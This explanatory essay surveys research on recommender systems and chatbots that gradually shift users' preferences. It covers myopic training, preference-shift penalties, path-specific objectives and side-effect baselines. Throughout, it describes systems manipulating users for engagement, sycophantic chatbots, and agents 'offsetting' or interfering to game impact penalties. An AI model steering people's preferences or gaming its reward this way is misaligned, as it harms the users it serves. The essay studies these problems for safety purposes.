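# Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts or Optimizing Long-Term User Outcomes: Two Remedies for Harm That Builds Up Across Interactions

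## How harm builds up across short interactions, and the two remedies

Recommender systems choose which stories, videos or products to show a person, and they usually learn from what the person does next, for example by recording clicks and adjusting to get more of them. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, on people's ratings of the answers. But the people who give this feedback change over time, partly because of the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, cite experiments in which changing what a platform displayed altered its users' behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences. A system can therefore harm users slowly, even if each interaction goes well by any immediate measure, because many small changes in what a user wants can add up to a large one that the user would never have chosen. How often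 this happens on real platforms is uncertain, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured it.

Researchers have proposed two remedies. One penalizes a system for shifting its users' preferences away from a course of change that designers trust, or withholds reward for anything it gains by doing so. The other bases the system's reward in training on how its users fare over the long run, so harm that builds up slowly lowers that reward.

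### A reader's taste over twenty sessions

Suppose a reader, Ines, signs up to a news feed to follow politics. The feed carries dry reports and sensational stories, and always shows her the kind she is more likely to open. On the first day she opens 30 per cent of the dry reports and 32 per cent of the sensational stories, because sensational headlines attract a few extra clicks even from people who think little of them. So the feed shows her a sensational story. She is about as likely to open it as a dry report, and she has no complaint.

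Suppose each sensational story Ines sees makes her 0.2 percentage points more likely to open the next, while her interest in dry reports stays the same. After twenty sessions of five sensational stories each, her chance of opening one has risen from 32 to 52 per cent. She now likes the feed and would say so in a survey. On the first day, she would have said she didn't want to become this sort of reader, but nobody asked, and no single recommendation would have seemed important enough to prompt the question.

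Ines moves along an axis taken from Carroll and colleagues' slides for their paper, with "dry journalism" at one end and "sensationalized news" at the other. Researchers at Facebook have also studied the feedback loop behind her drift, in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021). Their model assumes that users drift slightly towards recommended items that already suit them, and its recommender responds to the drift. With even a mild drift and no outside intervention, the model has no fixed point, a state in which further recommendations would leave preferences unchanged, and the recommendations concentrate more and more on one category. The researchers also ran an experiment on a large video recommender, in which they downranked videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Exposure to these videos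 fell and overall engagement rose by 2 per cent, so the concentrated feed had not been the best one even for engagement. The experiment measured viewing, though, so it doesn't show what those users wanted.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives an example outside news, in which a recommender optimizes for immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, fast clips, and may eventually reduce its users' appetite for long-form material.

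### Reward, horizon and myopic training

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a system that acts again and again. The designer specifies a *reward*, a number for each step, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward counts. Write $r_i$ for the reward at step $i$. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe ordinary training as a search for the policy that, at step $i$, maximizes

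$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big].$$

The first term is the reward for the present action. The second is the expected reward from all later steps up to step $T$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives distant rewards less weight. *Myopic training* uses only the first term, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to zero or the horizon to one step. More loosely, "myopic" also describes training on one short episode without counting rewards from later episodes.

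Changing one number in the example shows why myopia has been proposed as a safeguard. If Ines at first opens only 28 per cent of sensational stories, against 30 per cent of dry reports, a myopic feed, with a horizon of one step, shows the dry report every time. If a feed with a horizon of a hundred steps shows sensational stories from the start, it gets fewer clicks than dry reports would on the first ten, the same on the eleventh and more on every one after that. Its total is ahead by the twenty-second story, and over the hundred it collects about 38 clicks instead of 30. On these numbers, a system gains from changing Ines only if its reward includes the later steps.

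In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made the safety case for myopic learning. A system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Changing users improves only future performance, so a myopic learner has no incentive to do it. This approach is attractive partly because one change to the training removes the incentive for every form of manipulation that relies on delayed reward, so designers don't need to list those forms. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues prove formally that their own myopic method leaves a system with an incentive to control the current state and reward, but not later ones.

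Making a learner truly myopic can take more than setting $\gamma=0$. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point, so a learner that counts only present reward should never cooperate. Learners trained with $\gamma=0$ alone almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, a common tuning technique. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, because the outer loop selected for later rewards that the inner training ignored. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, failed the test in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

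*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a commercial example of the same problem, in which a recommender greedily picks whichever item has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on the data that the recommender generates, and the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. The effective horizon is then the whole session that the metric covers, even though the recommender chooses one item at a time.

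### Influence without an incentive

In the first set of numbers, Ines opens 32 per cent of sensational stories and 30 per cent of dry reports. Even if a company makes its feed completely myopic, the feed still shows her sensational stories every day, and she ends at 52 per cent, the same as without the safeguard.

The two versions of the example involve different kinds of influence. We can tell them apart by asking whether the action would still earn the most reward if Ines's taste could not change. With 28 against 30 it would not, because sensational stories are worth showing only if they change her taste. This is an *influence incentive*, a situation in which changing the user's preferences raises the training reward. With 32 against 30, the sensational story earns the most reward even if her taste stays fixed. The reward at horizon one counts only the click, so the change in Ines is a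 *side effect*. Myopia removes incentives that depend on later reward, but it does not prevent side effects, which can also build up over a thousand sessions.

Proponents of myopia acknowledged this limit. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, since the behaviour may still occur incidentally. They did not see this as purely a defect. They often prefer a system with no incentive to change people to one with an incentive to keep them as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence. Farquhar and colleagues concede in *MONA* that their method cannot fix sycophancy, in which a chatbot matches the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, because each flattering answer is rewarded immediately.

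Some writers use "incentive for influence" more broadly than others. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that an objective creates such an incentive whenever every optimal policy under it changes the user, so their term also covers accidental side effects. In one of their examples, a recommender with a horizon of one step serves clickbait because it gets more immediate engagement, and this leaves users disillusioned. On the narrower usage, the disillusionment is a side effect, because it does not increase the system's reward.

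In simulation, a recommender can noticeably shift users' preferences even when it has no incentive to do so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a toy news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, in which users always grow more interested in the topics they see. Removing the incentive to control preferences slowed this drift without meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not end it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they show a user the same topic more often. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive is enough only where preferences are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to harm them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people keep thinking for themselves under pressure from many sides.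 If they are right, myopia protects users' political beliefs better than their taste in news.

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one on the same group of simulated users. The long-horizon system pushed their preferences strongly into one region, and the myopic system pushed them the same way but less far. Average engagement per user was 7.49 under the long-horizon system and 5.71 under the myopic one. When the researchers valued the same chosen items by users' initial preferences, the figures fell to −0.08 and 1.99. Myopia therefore reduced the shift, but about two thirds of the value that the myopic system seemed to deliver depended on users' changed preferences. In both simulations the researchers built the tendency to drift into the users, and Carroll and colleagues picked a setting in which a long-horizon system would profit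 from shifting preferences. The results show that harm can accumulate under myopia, but they provide little evidence of how much of it real feeds cause.

### A model in which the user changes

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning has no place for any of this. It works with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. To represent a user like Ines, Carroll and colleagues introduced the *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, a tuple

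$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as the stories available today and those Ines has already read, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system. $\Theta$ is the set of the human's *cognitive states*. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, since one recommendation can change both what Ines has read and what she will want to read tomorrow. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. Ines may rate the twentieth celebrity scandal low given her cognitive state on the first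 day but high given her cognitive state in the twentieth session, and the tuple does not specify which rating should count.

The model does allow an exact definition of influence. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be an inactive policy, one that always takes the action of doing nothing, and let $\xi^\theta=(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person passes through over $H$ steps. The *natural* evolution is the probability distribution over such sequences under the inactive policy. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

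$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Influence is thus a departure from what would have happened anyway. If Ines would have turned to scandal stories during an election campaign with or without the feed, the feed has not influenced her in this respect. But a feed that kept her taste fixed when it would otherwise have matured has influenced her, even though her taste is the same on the last day as on the first. Influence in this sense isn't necessarily bad, since a good language tutor influences every pupil.

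Penalizing induced preference shifts is difficult because it requires an inactive policy as a baseline. Doing nothing is easy to define for a robot arm but harder to define for a news feed, which has to show something. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in for having no recommender. But random recommendations can also shift people's interests, as they do in the toy environment of Farquhar and colleagues.

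### Penalize the shift, or reward the outcome

One remedy penalizes the preference shift itself. Designers choose a *baseline*, a course of preferences that they trust, such as the user's preferences at the start or those expected without the system, and lower the system's reward as the user's actual preferences depart from it. Carroll and colleagues call the trusted courses "safe shifts". They claim only that a system that stays close to a safe shift is unlikely to do great damage, not that they know which changes are good. *Constructive Alignment* restates the idea as "bounded influence", a limit on the total divergence, over a given horizon, between the user's preferences and the course they would take under a reference policy. A related proposal, the path-specific objective, doesn't limit preference change but excludes any reward that comes about through the user's preferences. For Ines,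 a large enough penalty would outweigh the two extra clicks per hundred that sensational stories bring on the first day, so the drift would never start.

The other remedy lengthens the horizon by rewarding the system for a delayed measure instead of clicks, such as whether the user is still there months later, the answer to a later survey, or the user's own judgment in hindsight. Suppose that after three months of scandal Ines notices that she no longer knows what parliament is doing, and cancels her account. A feed trained on clicks has already been rewarded by then, but one trained on retention loses reward for the choices that led her to leave. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait in their example, and they report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

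The penalty is hard to specify because someone has to decide which changes in a person are acceptable. If the baseline is Ines's taste on the first day, the feed is also penalized for getting her interested in long investigative pieces that she would be glad to have discovered. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete and that their method will penalize some harmless policies. Long-term training needs no such list, but it makes the system's reward depend on Ines's future again, which myopia was meant to prevent. If she never cancels and comes to love the scandal stories, her retention and survey answers both count as successes, and on the 28 per cent version of her numbers the feed again gains by leading her to that point. Better engineering may not resolve this conflict. When Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a DR-MDP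 in 2024, each one either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the only policy it allowed was to do nothing.

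## Penalizing departures from a safe preference trajectory

Nobody has a list of the good ways for a reader's preferences to change, so under the shift penalty designers specify only a few that they trust. Carroll and colleagues defend the penalty by comparing it with what companies already do. Engagement metrics assign no value, positive or negative, to a change in what people want, so a recommender that completely overwrote a reader's tastes would score well as long as the reader kept clicking. Using such a metric means treating every preference change as harmless, which is hard to defend. A company can't stay neutral either, because any feed it chooses will influence readers somehow. A crude estimate of the harm from preference changes therefore only has to be better than assuming there is none.

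In their talk slides, Carroll and colleagues divide the work into monitoring, quantifying and optimizing. A company predicts how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, measures how far those shifts depart from trusted ones, and trains the recommender to keep the departure small. It could also skip the training and refuse to launch a recommender whose predicted shifts depart too far.

### Predicting preferences under an untried recommender

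The method represents a user's preferences at step $t$ by a vector $u_t$ and the item the user picks by a vector $x_t$. The value of the item to the user is the product $\hat r_t(u_t)=u_t^\top x_t$, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. At each step the recommender shows a *slate*, a list of items, and the user picks one. The researchers assume that they know the rule behind the pick:

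$$\mathbb{P}(x_t=x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;\mathbb{P}(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u_t}.$$

The first factor is the share of the slate $s_t$ made up of items of type $x$, and the second favours items that suit the user. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the user chooses items that suit them. At $\beta=0$ the user picks from the slate at random, and at high $\beta$ the user almost always picks the best match.

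A platform's logs record slates and choices but not preferences, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to predict a probability distribution over a user's next preferences from the user's history. The choice rule turns that distribution into a predicted pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users picked. Since the network can predict choices only through preferences, it has to learn how preferences change. This method relies on the assumed choice rule, and critics doubt that behaviour reveals preferences at all.

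The researchers use simulation to test a new recommender before any user has used it. They take a user's history, have the recommender propose a slate, sample a choice from the network's prediction, add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat. They then average over many simulations to forecast preferences under the new recommender.

The penalty also requires estimating how users' preferences would have developed without the platform, which is harder because an established platform has already shifted their present tastes. The researchers train two more networks for this. One infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, and the other predicts how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. In their tests, these predictions were generally less accurate than the ordinary forecasts. They attribute this to the approximate starting point and to the need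 to predict preferences under a recommender other than the one in the data.

### Two baselines and a distance

Carroll and colleagues tried two baselines. The cruder one holds the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, fixed. The other is the natural preference trajectory, ideally that of a user who could see and digest all the available content and fully control how their tastes developed. No such user exists, so the trajectory is approximated by $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, the preferences a user would develop under a random recommender, which at least isn't designed to steer preferences.

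The two baselines can give different results for the same reader. In the version where Ines opens 32 per cent of sensational stories on the first day, the initial baseline stays at 32 per cent permanently. A random feed would make about half of her first hundred stories sensational. Each of those adds 0.2 percentage points, so her natural trajectory would climb to 42 per cent. Measured against that trajectory, half of the drift to 52 per cent is safe.

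The distance between the actual and the safe trajectory compares two valuations of the same picks:

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks under the recommender $\pi$, and $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences at that point. The distance is large if users like what they pick but would have cared little for it if their preferences had changed only in the trusted way.

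The training objective is engagement minus the two distances, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Let $\hat r_t(u_0)$ and $\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$ be the value of the item actually picked, judged by each baseline. Then

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^\pi)\big]-\lambda_1 D(u^\pi,u_0)-\lambda_2 D(u^\pi,u^{\text{rnd}})$$
$$=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,\hat r_t(u_t^\pi)+\lambda_1\hat r_t(u_0)+\lambda_2\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big].$$

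If $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ is below 1, dividing by $1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the form that the researchers print,

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^\pi)+\nu_1'\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2'\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big],\qquad \nu_i'=\frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

So the penalty is equivalent to scoring each recommendation by a weighted sum of its value under the user's current preferences, their earlier preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The experiments weighted all three equally, with $\nu_1'=\nu_2'=1$, which corresponds to $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1/3$. Carroll and colleagues describe the sum as a way of hedging between several reasonable definitions of value.

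Whether the penalty stops the feed from shifting Ines's taste depends on its weight, $\lambda$. If we treat her chance of opening a story as its value to her and use only the initial baseline, we can work out how large $\lambda$ must be. In the version where she starts with a 28 per cent chance of opening a sensational story and a 30 per cent chance of opening a dry report, a hundred sensational stories bring about 38 clicks, but with her first-day taste she would have opened only 28 of them. The penalized total is $38-10\lambda$, compared with 30 for a hundred dry reports, so the feed shows her dry reports instead once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.8. A weight of one half, which counts her present and first-day tastes equally, is too small here.

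In the version where she starts at 32 per cent, no weight up to 1 protects her. Sensational stories score higher than dry reports by both her first-day taste and her current taste, so the feed shows them and her taste drifts. A weight above 1 would cut the drift short, but it would also give her present enjoyment a negative weight, rewarding the feed for showing her things she had stopped liking. The problem is this particular distance, which measures a shift only through the value of the items a user picks. A heavy enough penalty on the change in her taste itself, regardless of what she reads, would hold her near 32 per cent. The researchers say that other distances could easily replace theirs.

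### Results in simulation

Real users' preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they could read off. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a user values an item more the smaller the angle between it and the user's preference. All the users start with preferences near 130 degrees. Their preferences then change by a rule adapted from an economic model by Bernheim and co-authors (2021), in which people choose their preferences. Users move towards preferences that they expect future slates to satisfy, and they expect those slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences around the circle by showing many similar items.

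The researchers made two places on the circle attractive by having users there choose more consistently, which raises the engagement a recommender can get. The stronger one is at 270 degrees and the weaker one at 80. Under random recommendations, most users drift to 80. The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the user models and 2,500 to check them.

They first trained four recommenders directly on the artificial users, as if a company could experiment freely on real users. Each number below is the total over a trajectory, averaged across 1,000 trajectories.

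| Recommender | Engagement, current preferences | Same picks, initial preferences | Same picks, natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender moves users' preferences towards 270 degrees. The penalty keeps them much closer to both baselines and raises the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. Engagement falls by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, though the paper calls this loss slight. That is about 8 per cent below the engagement of the plain myopic system.

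The penalty helped the myopic recommender less, raising its summed score from 9.69 to 12.90 and its engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. The researchers describe this system's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, because it pursues the penalized objective one step at a time. Keeping someone near a trajectory takes planning, because today's slate affects tomorrow's preferences. In this experiment the penalty helped most in a system that could plan ahead, an ability that myopic training removes in order to make systems safe.

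The rise to 16.05 shows that the optimization worked, since the penalized systems were trained to maximize the summed score. It doesn't show that users were better off, and the experiment has no separate measure of that. The engagement column and the plots of users' preferences are more informative. The column shows how much engagement is lost by protecting users, and the plots show that their preferences stayed closer to where they began or would naturally have gone. Because the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation increases engagement, the table shows that a penalty can restrain a recommender there, but not how often real feeds face such a setting.

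The "distance" from initial preferences can also be negative, which is odd for a distance. For the penalized long-horizon system, engagement minus the value measured by initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. Users' tastes had moved, and the system was showing them things that suited their old tastes better than their new ones. The objective gave the system a bonus for this.

### When the company has to guess

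No company could train this way, because it cannot observe its customers' preferences and should not expose them to half-trained systems. The researchers therefore repeated the long-horizon experiment, using the learned user model in place of users during training, and then tested the results on the artificial users. The penalized recommender did almost as well as it had when trained on the artificial users directly. It scored 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalized one, and had engagement of 5.48, against 6.40.

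The learned model was less reliable as a monitor. It estimated the unpenalized system's summed score at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. Judged by natural preferences, the users' picks had a true value of −1.83, but the model estimated +1.48. It still ranked the penalized system well above the unpenalized one, which is the comparison the researchers stress. A company could therefore have used the model to choose correctly between the two feeds, but if it had used the model to judge whether a single feed was acceptable, it could have approved the harmful one.

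Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a wrong choice rule, in which $\beta$ varied around the circle differently than it did for the artificial users. The network still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference with full knowledge of how users change, though larger errors in the rule made these predictions worse. Its error in predicting choices also rose with the error in the rule. A company can observe users' choices, so it could try several rules and keep the one that predicts them best. But the researchers tested only prediction, and did not report training a penalized recommender with the wrong rule.

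The logs were also more favorable to the method than real ones are likely to be. Half came from a recommender that chose its slates at random, and the other half from one that did so 80 per cent of the time. A commercial feed that always shows its best guess produces little data on how people's preferences change under random recommendations, and the natural baseline depends on that data.

### How a baseline can reward the wrong behaviour

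Researchers working on robots and game-playing agents faced the problem of choosing a baseline earlier. They wanted to stop an agent from breaking things on the way to its goal without listing everything it could break. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) lower the agent's reward according to how much the current state of the world differs from a baseline state. They show that natural choices of baseline can create new incentives for bad behaviour.

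If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes it would not cause, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. In a toy example, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer in a restaurant. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But if the customer eats the sushi, the world moves irreversibly away from its starting state, so the penalized agent removes the dish from the belt.

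An initial-preference baseline gives a recommender a similar incentive. Suppose Ines has a child and starts to care about schools, independently of the feed. Judged by her first-day preferences, stories about schools are worth little, so the feed scores better if she keeps choosing what she used to like. The recommender can therefore raise its score by showing her more of the old material and slowing the change. Carroll and colleagues recognize this, and say that they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. Adding the natural baseline weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because Ines's first-day preferences are still one of the three standards used to score the feed.

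Krakovna and colleagues' second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. This prevents interference, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another toy world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty, a behavior the researchers call *offsetting*.

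A health app could create the same incentive. Suppose its chatbot earns a single reward when a user has gone thirty days without craving a cigarette, and is penalized for any departure from the cravings the user would have had without the app. From day thirty-one, the chatbot has already earned the reward but is penalized for every further day without craving, so training favours bringing the craving back. Feeds are less exposed to this because they earn engagement from a new taste at every session. Undoing the change increases a feed's total reward only if the continuing penalty is larger than the reward from continuing engagement.

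Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to compare each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. This penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, and reversing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. In their toy worlds, this *stepwise* baseline avoided both interference and offsetting when they combined it with a suitable measure of deviation and forecasts of delayed effects. But it penalizes slow drift much less than the initial baseline does. If Ines reads a hundred sensational stories, a stepwise penalty counts 0.2 percentage points of drift each time, or 20 points in all. The initial baseline counts all the drift so far again at every story, which adds up to 990 points. The stepwise weight would have to be about fifty times as large to deter the agent from showing her the same feed.

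The penalty can also apply when a system undoes its own effects. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that this kind of offsetting is often right. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind itself so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase, but a stepwise baseline gives it no credit for closing the door. By the same logic, a feed that had spent a year making Ines fond of scandal would incur a second penalty for leading her back. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no baseline at the time allowed good offsetting while preventing bad offsetting.

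They raise two further difficulties that apply to people. First, doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, as when a system is steering a car on a motorway. It can be similarly dangerous when a user's friends are already drawing him into gambling. (Whether a natural course of change deserves any deference is a separate dispute.) Second, in a world where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, every action leads far from the baseline. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting, while a weak one permits harmful changes as well as harmless ones. The same problem arises for a feed if tastes depend heavily on chance encounters, so that one good article can start a lifelong interest.

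### Later benchmarks

The recommender benchmarks that followed mostly measure shifts and leave the penalizing to others. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a test framework called Mirror. It first shows every document to each simulated user alone, before any recommendations, and records how likely the user is to click. The top-scoring documents are that user's favourites. Mirror then lets a recommender interact with the users and compares the click rate $C$ and the share of clicks that go to favourites, $F$, with the same quantities under a ranking by initial preference, marked $U$:

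$$\text{ManiScore}=\exp\Big(\max\Big\{\tfrac{F_U-F}{F_U+F},0\Big\}+\max\Big\{\tfrac{C-C_U}{C_U+C},0\Big\}\Big).$$

A score of 1 means no manipulation. The score rises as users click more in total and less on what they originally liked. For repeated interactions, the researchers add a measure of preference shift that runs from 0 (the user's ranked list of favourites is unchanged) to 1 (the list is entirely different).

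Their more realistic tests simulated users with models trained on logs of real behaviour. One test used records from games by the Chinese company NetEase. A recommender that always ranked by initial preferences got clicks on 44 per cent of items, nearly all of them favourites. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks reached 55 per cent, but only 57 per cent of those clicks went to favourites. Ordinary click predictors fell in between. When one of them, BERT4Rec, took account of users' most recent behaviour, its click rate rose from 46 to 49 per cent, but the share of clicks going to favourites fell from 69 to 61 per cent.

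Zhu and colleagues also varied the training data and found that recommenders that learned from the logs of a manipulative predecessor tended to become more manipulative, including ones that only predict clicks and do no planning. Influence can therefore also arise this way without an incentive, and a penalty on the policy would address it where a shorter horizon would not. The researchers call for designing recommenders by optimizing under a limit on manipulation, but they did not test such a limit.

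The choice of baseline also matters a lot. In the NetEase test, the measured preference shift was 0.77 under the click-maximizing recommender and 0.65 under the one that served users' initial preferences faithfully, so most of the shift happened even under the recommender that the benchmark treats as blameless. In one of the artificial tests, the "manipulative" planner earned its extra clicks by moving users to topics with better documents. Mirror counts any change in preferences that raises clicks or revenue as manipulation, even if the user has discovered something better. The paper's users are models fitted to real logs, although it concludes that "real users" can be manipulated.

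Another approach penalizes harm directly. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model how recommendations change users' interests and their tendency to consume harmful content, then look for the policy with the best tradeoff between clicks and harm once interests have settled. On a simulated film service initialized with real data, their policies got more clicks and caused less harm than the alternatives. This approach doesn't require deciding which preferences are safe, but someone must identify the harmful films in advance, which the penalty on preference shifts was meant to make unnecessary.

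Simulated users have grown more elaborate. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), language models simulate the users. Each user has a base profile drawn from a person's history, a second profile that changes as recommendations arrive, and a memory on which it periodically reflects. Keeping the two profiles separate gives the experimenter a baseline of initial preferences without extra work. But these users change the way a language model predicts people would, so a penalty tuned on them would inherit the model's mistakes.

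### Measurements on real people

Outsiders have trouble measuring preference shifts on commercial platforms. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder over time for customers to change their preferences, but had access to only a biased fraction of the data the recommender uses.

Chatbots are easier to study, because researchers can recruit people and assign them a system. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for such a conversation in future. They made that choice right after talking, so the effect may have been temporary. The researchers then ran a month-long study with OpenAI in which participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot daily for personal matters, for impersonal ones or for whatever they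 liked. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through twelve sessions over three weeks and reports the effect named in its title. A penalty based only on people's preferences about chatbots would miss this shift in what they want from one another.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, illustrates why such measurements need a comparison group. With each session, participants volunteered more about themselves, felt closer to the chatbot, and rated it more useful. Closeness and usefulness ratings rose in every condition of the experiment. Under an initial-preference baseline, all of this increase would count as an effect of the system being tested, although much of it may come from getting used to any chatbot.

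None of these studies trained a system with a shift penalty, so the evidence that the penalty works still comes from artificial users. But they suggest a better way to get the baseline than simulating it. A company could randomly assign some users to a neutral version of its product and observe how their preferences develop. That would yield a natural trajectory for the average user, but Carroll and colleagues' objective requires one for each individual. No experiment can observe that, because the same person cannot both use the system and go without it.

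## Rewarding only effects that do not run through the user's preferences

A shift penalty can give a feed an incentive to prevent changes such as Ines's new interest in schools. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this in their 2022 paper on *path-specific objectives*, which reward a system for the effects of its actions except those that come about through the user's preferences. A feed trained this way gains nothing by making Ines fonder of scandal or by keeping her away from stories about schools.

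The two remedies can look almost the same on paper. If designers put the penalty's whole weight on Ines's initial preferences, the feed is rewarded for each story she picks according to how much her first-day taste would value it. But she picks with her present taste, so the feed still gets more reward if that taste stays close to her first-day taste. A path-specific objective uses a substituted taste both to predict her picks and to value them, so changing her actual taste can't raise the score of any choice the feed makes.

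### Reading an incentive off a diagram

The proposal relies on *causal influence diagrams*, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues used in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to work out which parts of the world a system gains by influencing. A diagram has nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. A decision node stands for the system's action, utility nodes for what the system is rewarded for in training, and the other nodes for facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and an arrow into the decision node means that the system observes that fact before it acts. A simple diagram for Ines's feed has nodes for the stories shown, her taste and her clicks. The stories affect her clicks directly, since she can only open what she sees, and indirectly, by changing her taste.

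The researchers define an *instrumental control incentive* with a hypothetical choice. Suppose the system could pick an action $d$ purely for its effect on some variable $X$, while everything else followed from the action it really took. If that extra choice would make a difference to the expected reward, the system has an incentive to control $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big].$$

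Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the system observes before deciding, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows whether such an incentive is possible. It is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to a utility node. Whatever the numbers are, the action can't change $X$ without arrows from the decision to $X$, and changing $X$ can't change the reward without arrows from $X$ to the utility. A complete chain means only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. For Ines's feed, the chain runs from stories to taste to clicks, so the incentive is possible.

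According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over the variable. The paper shows that both require the same patterns of arrows.

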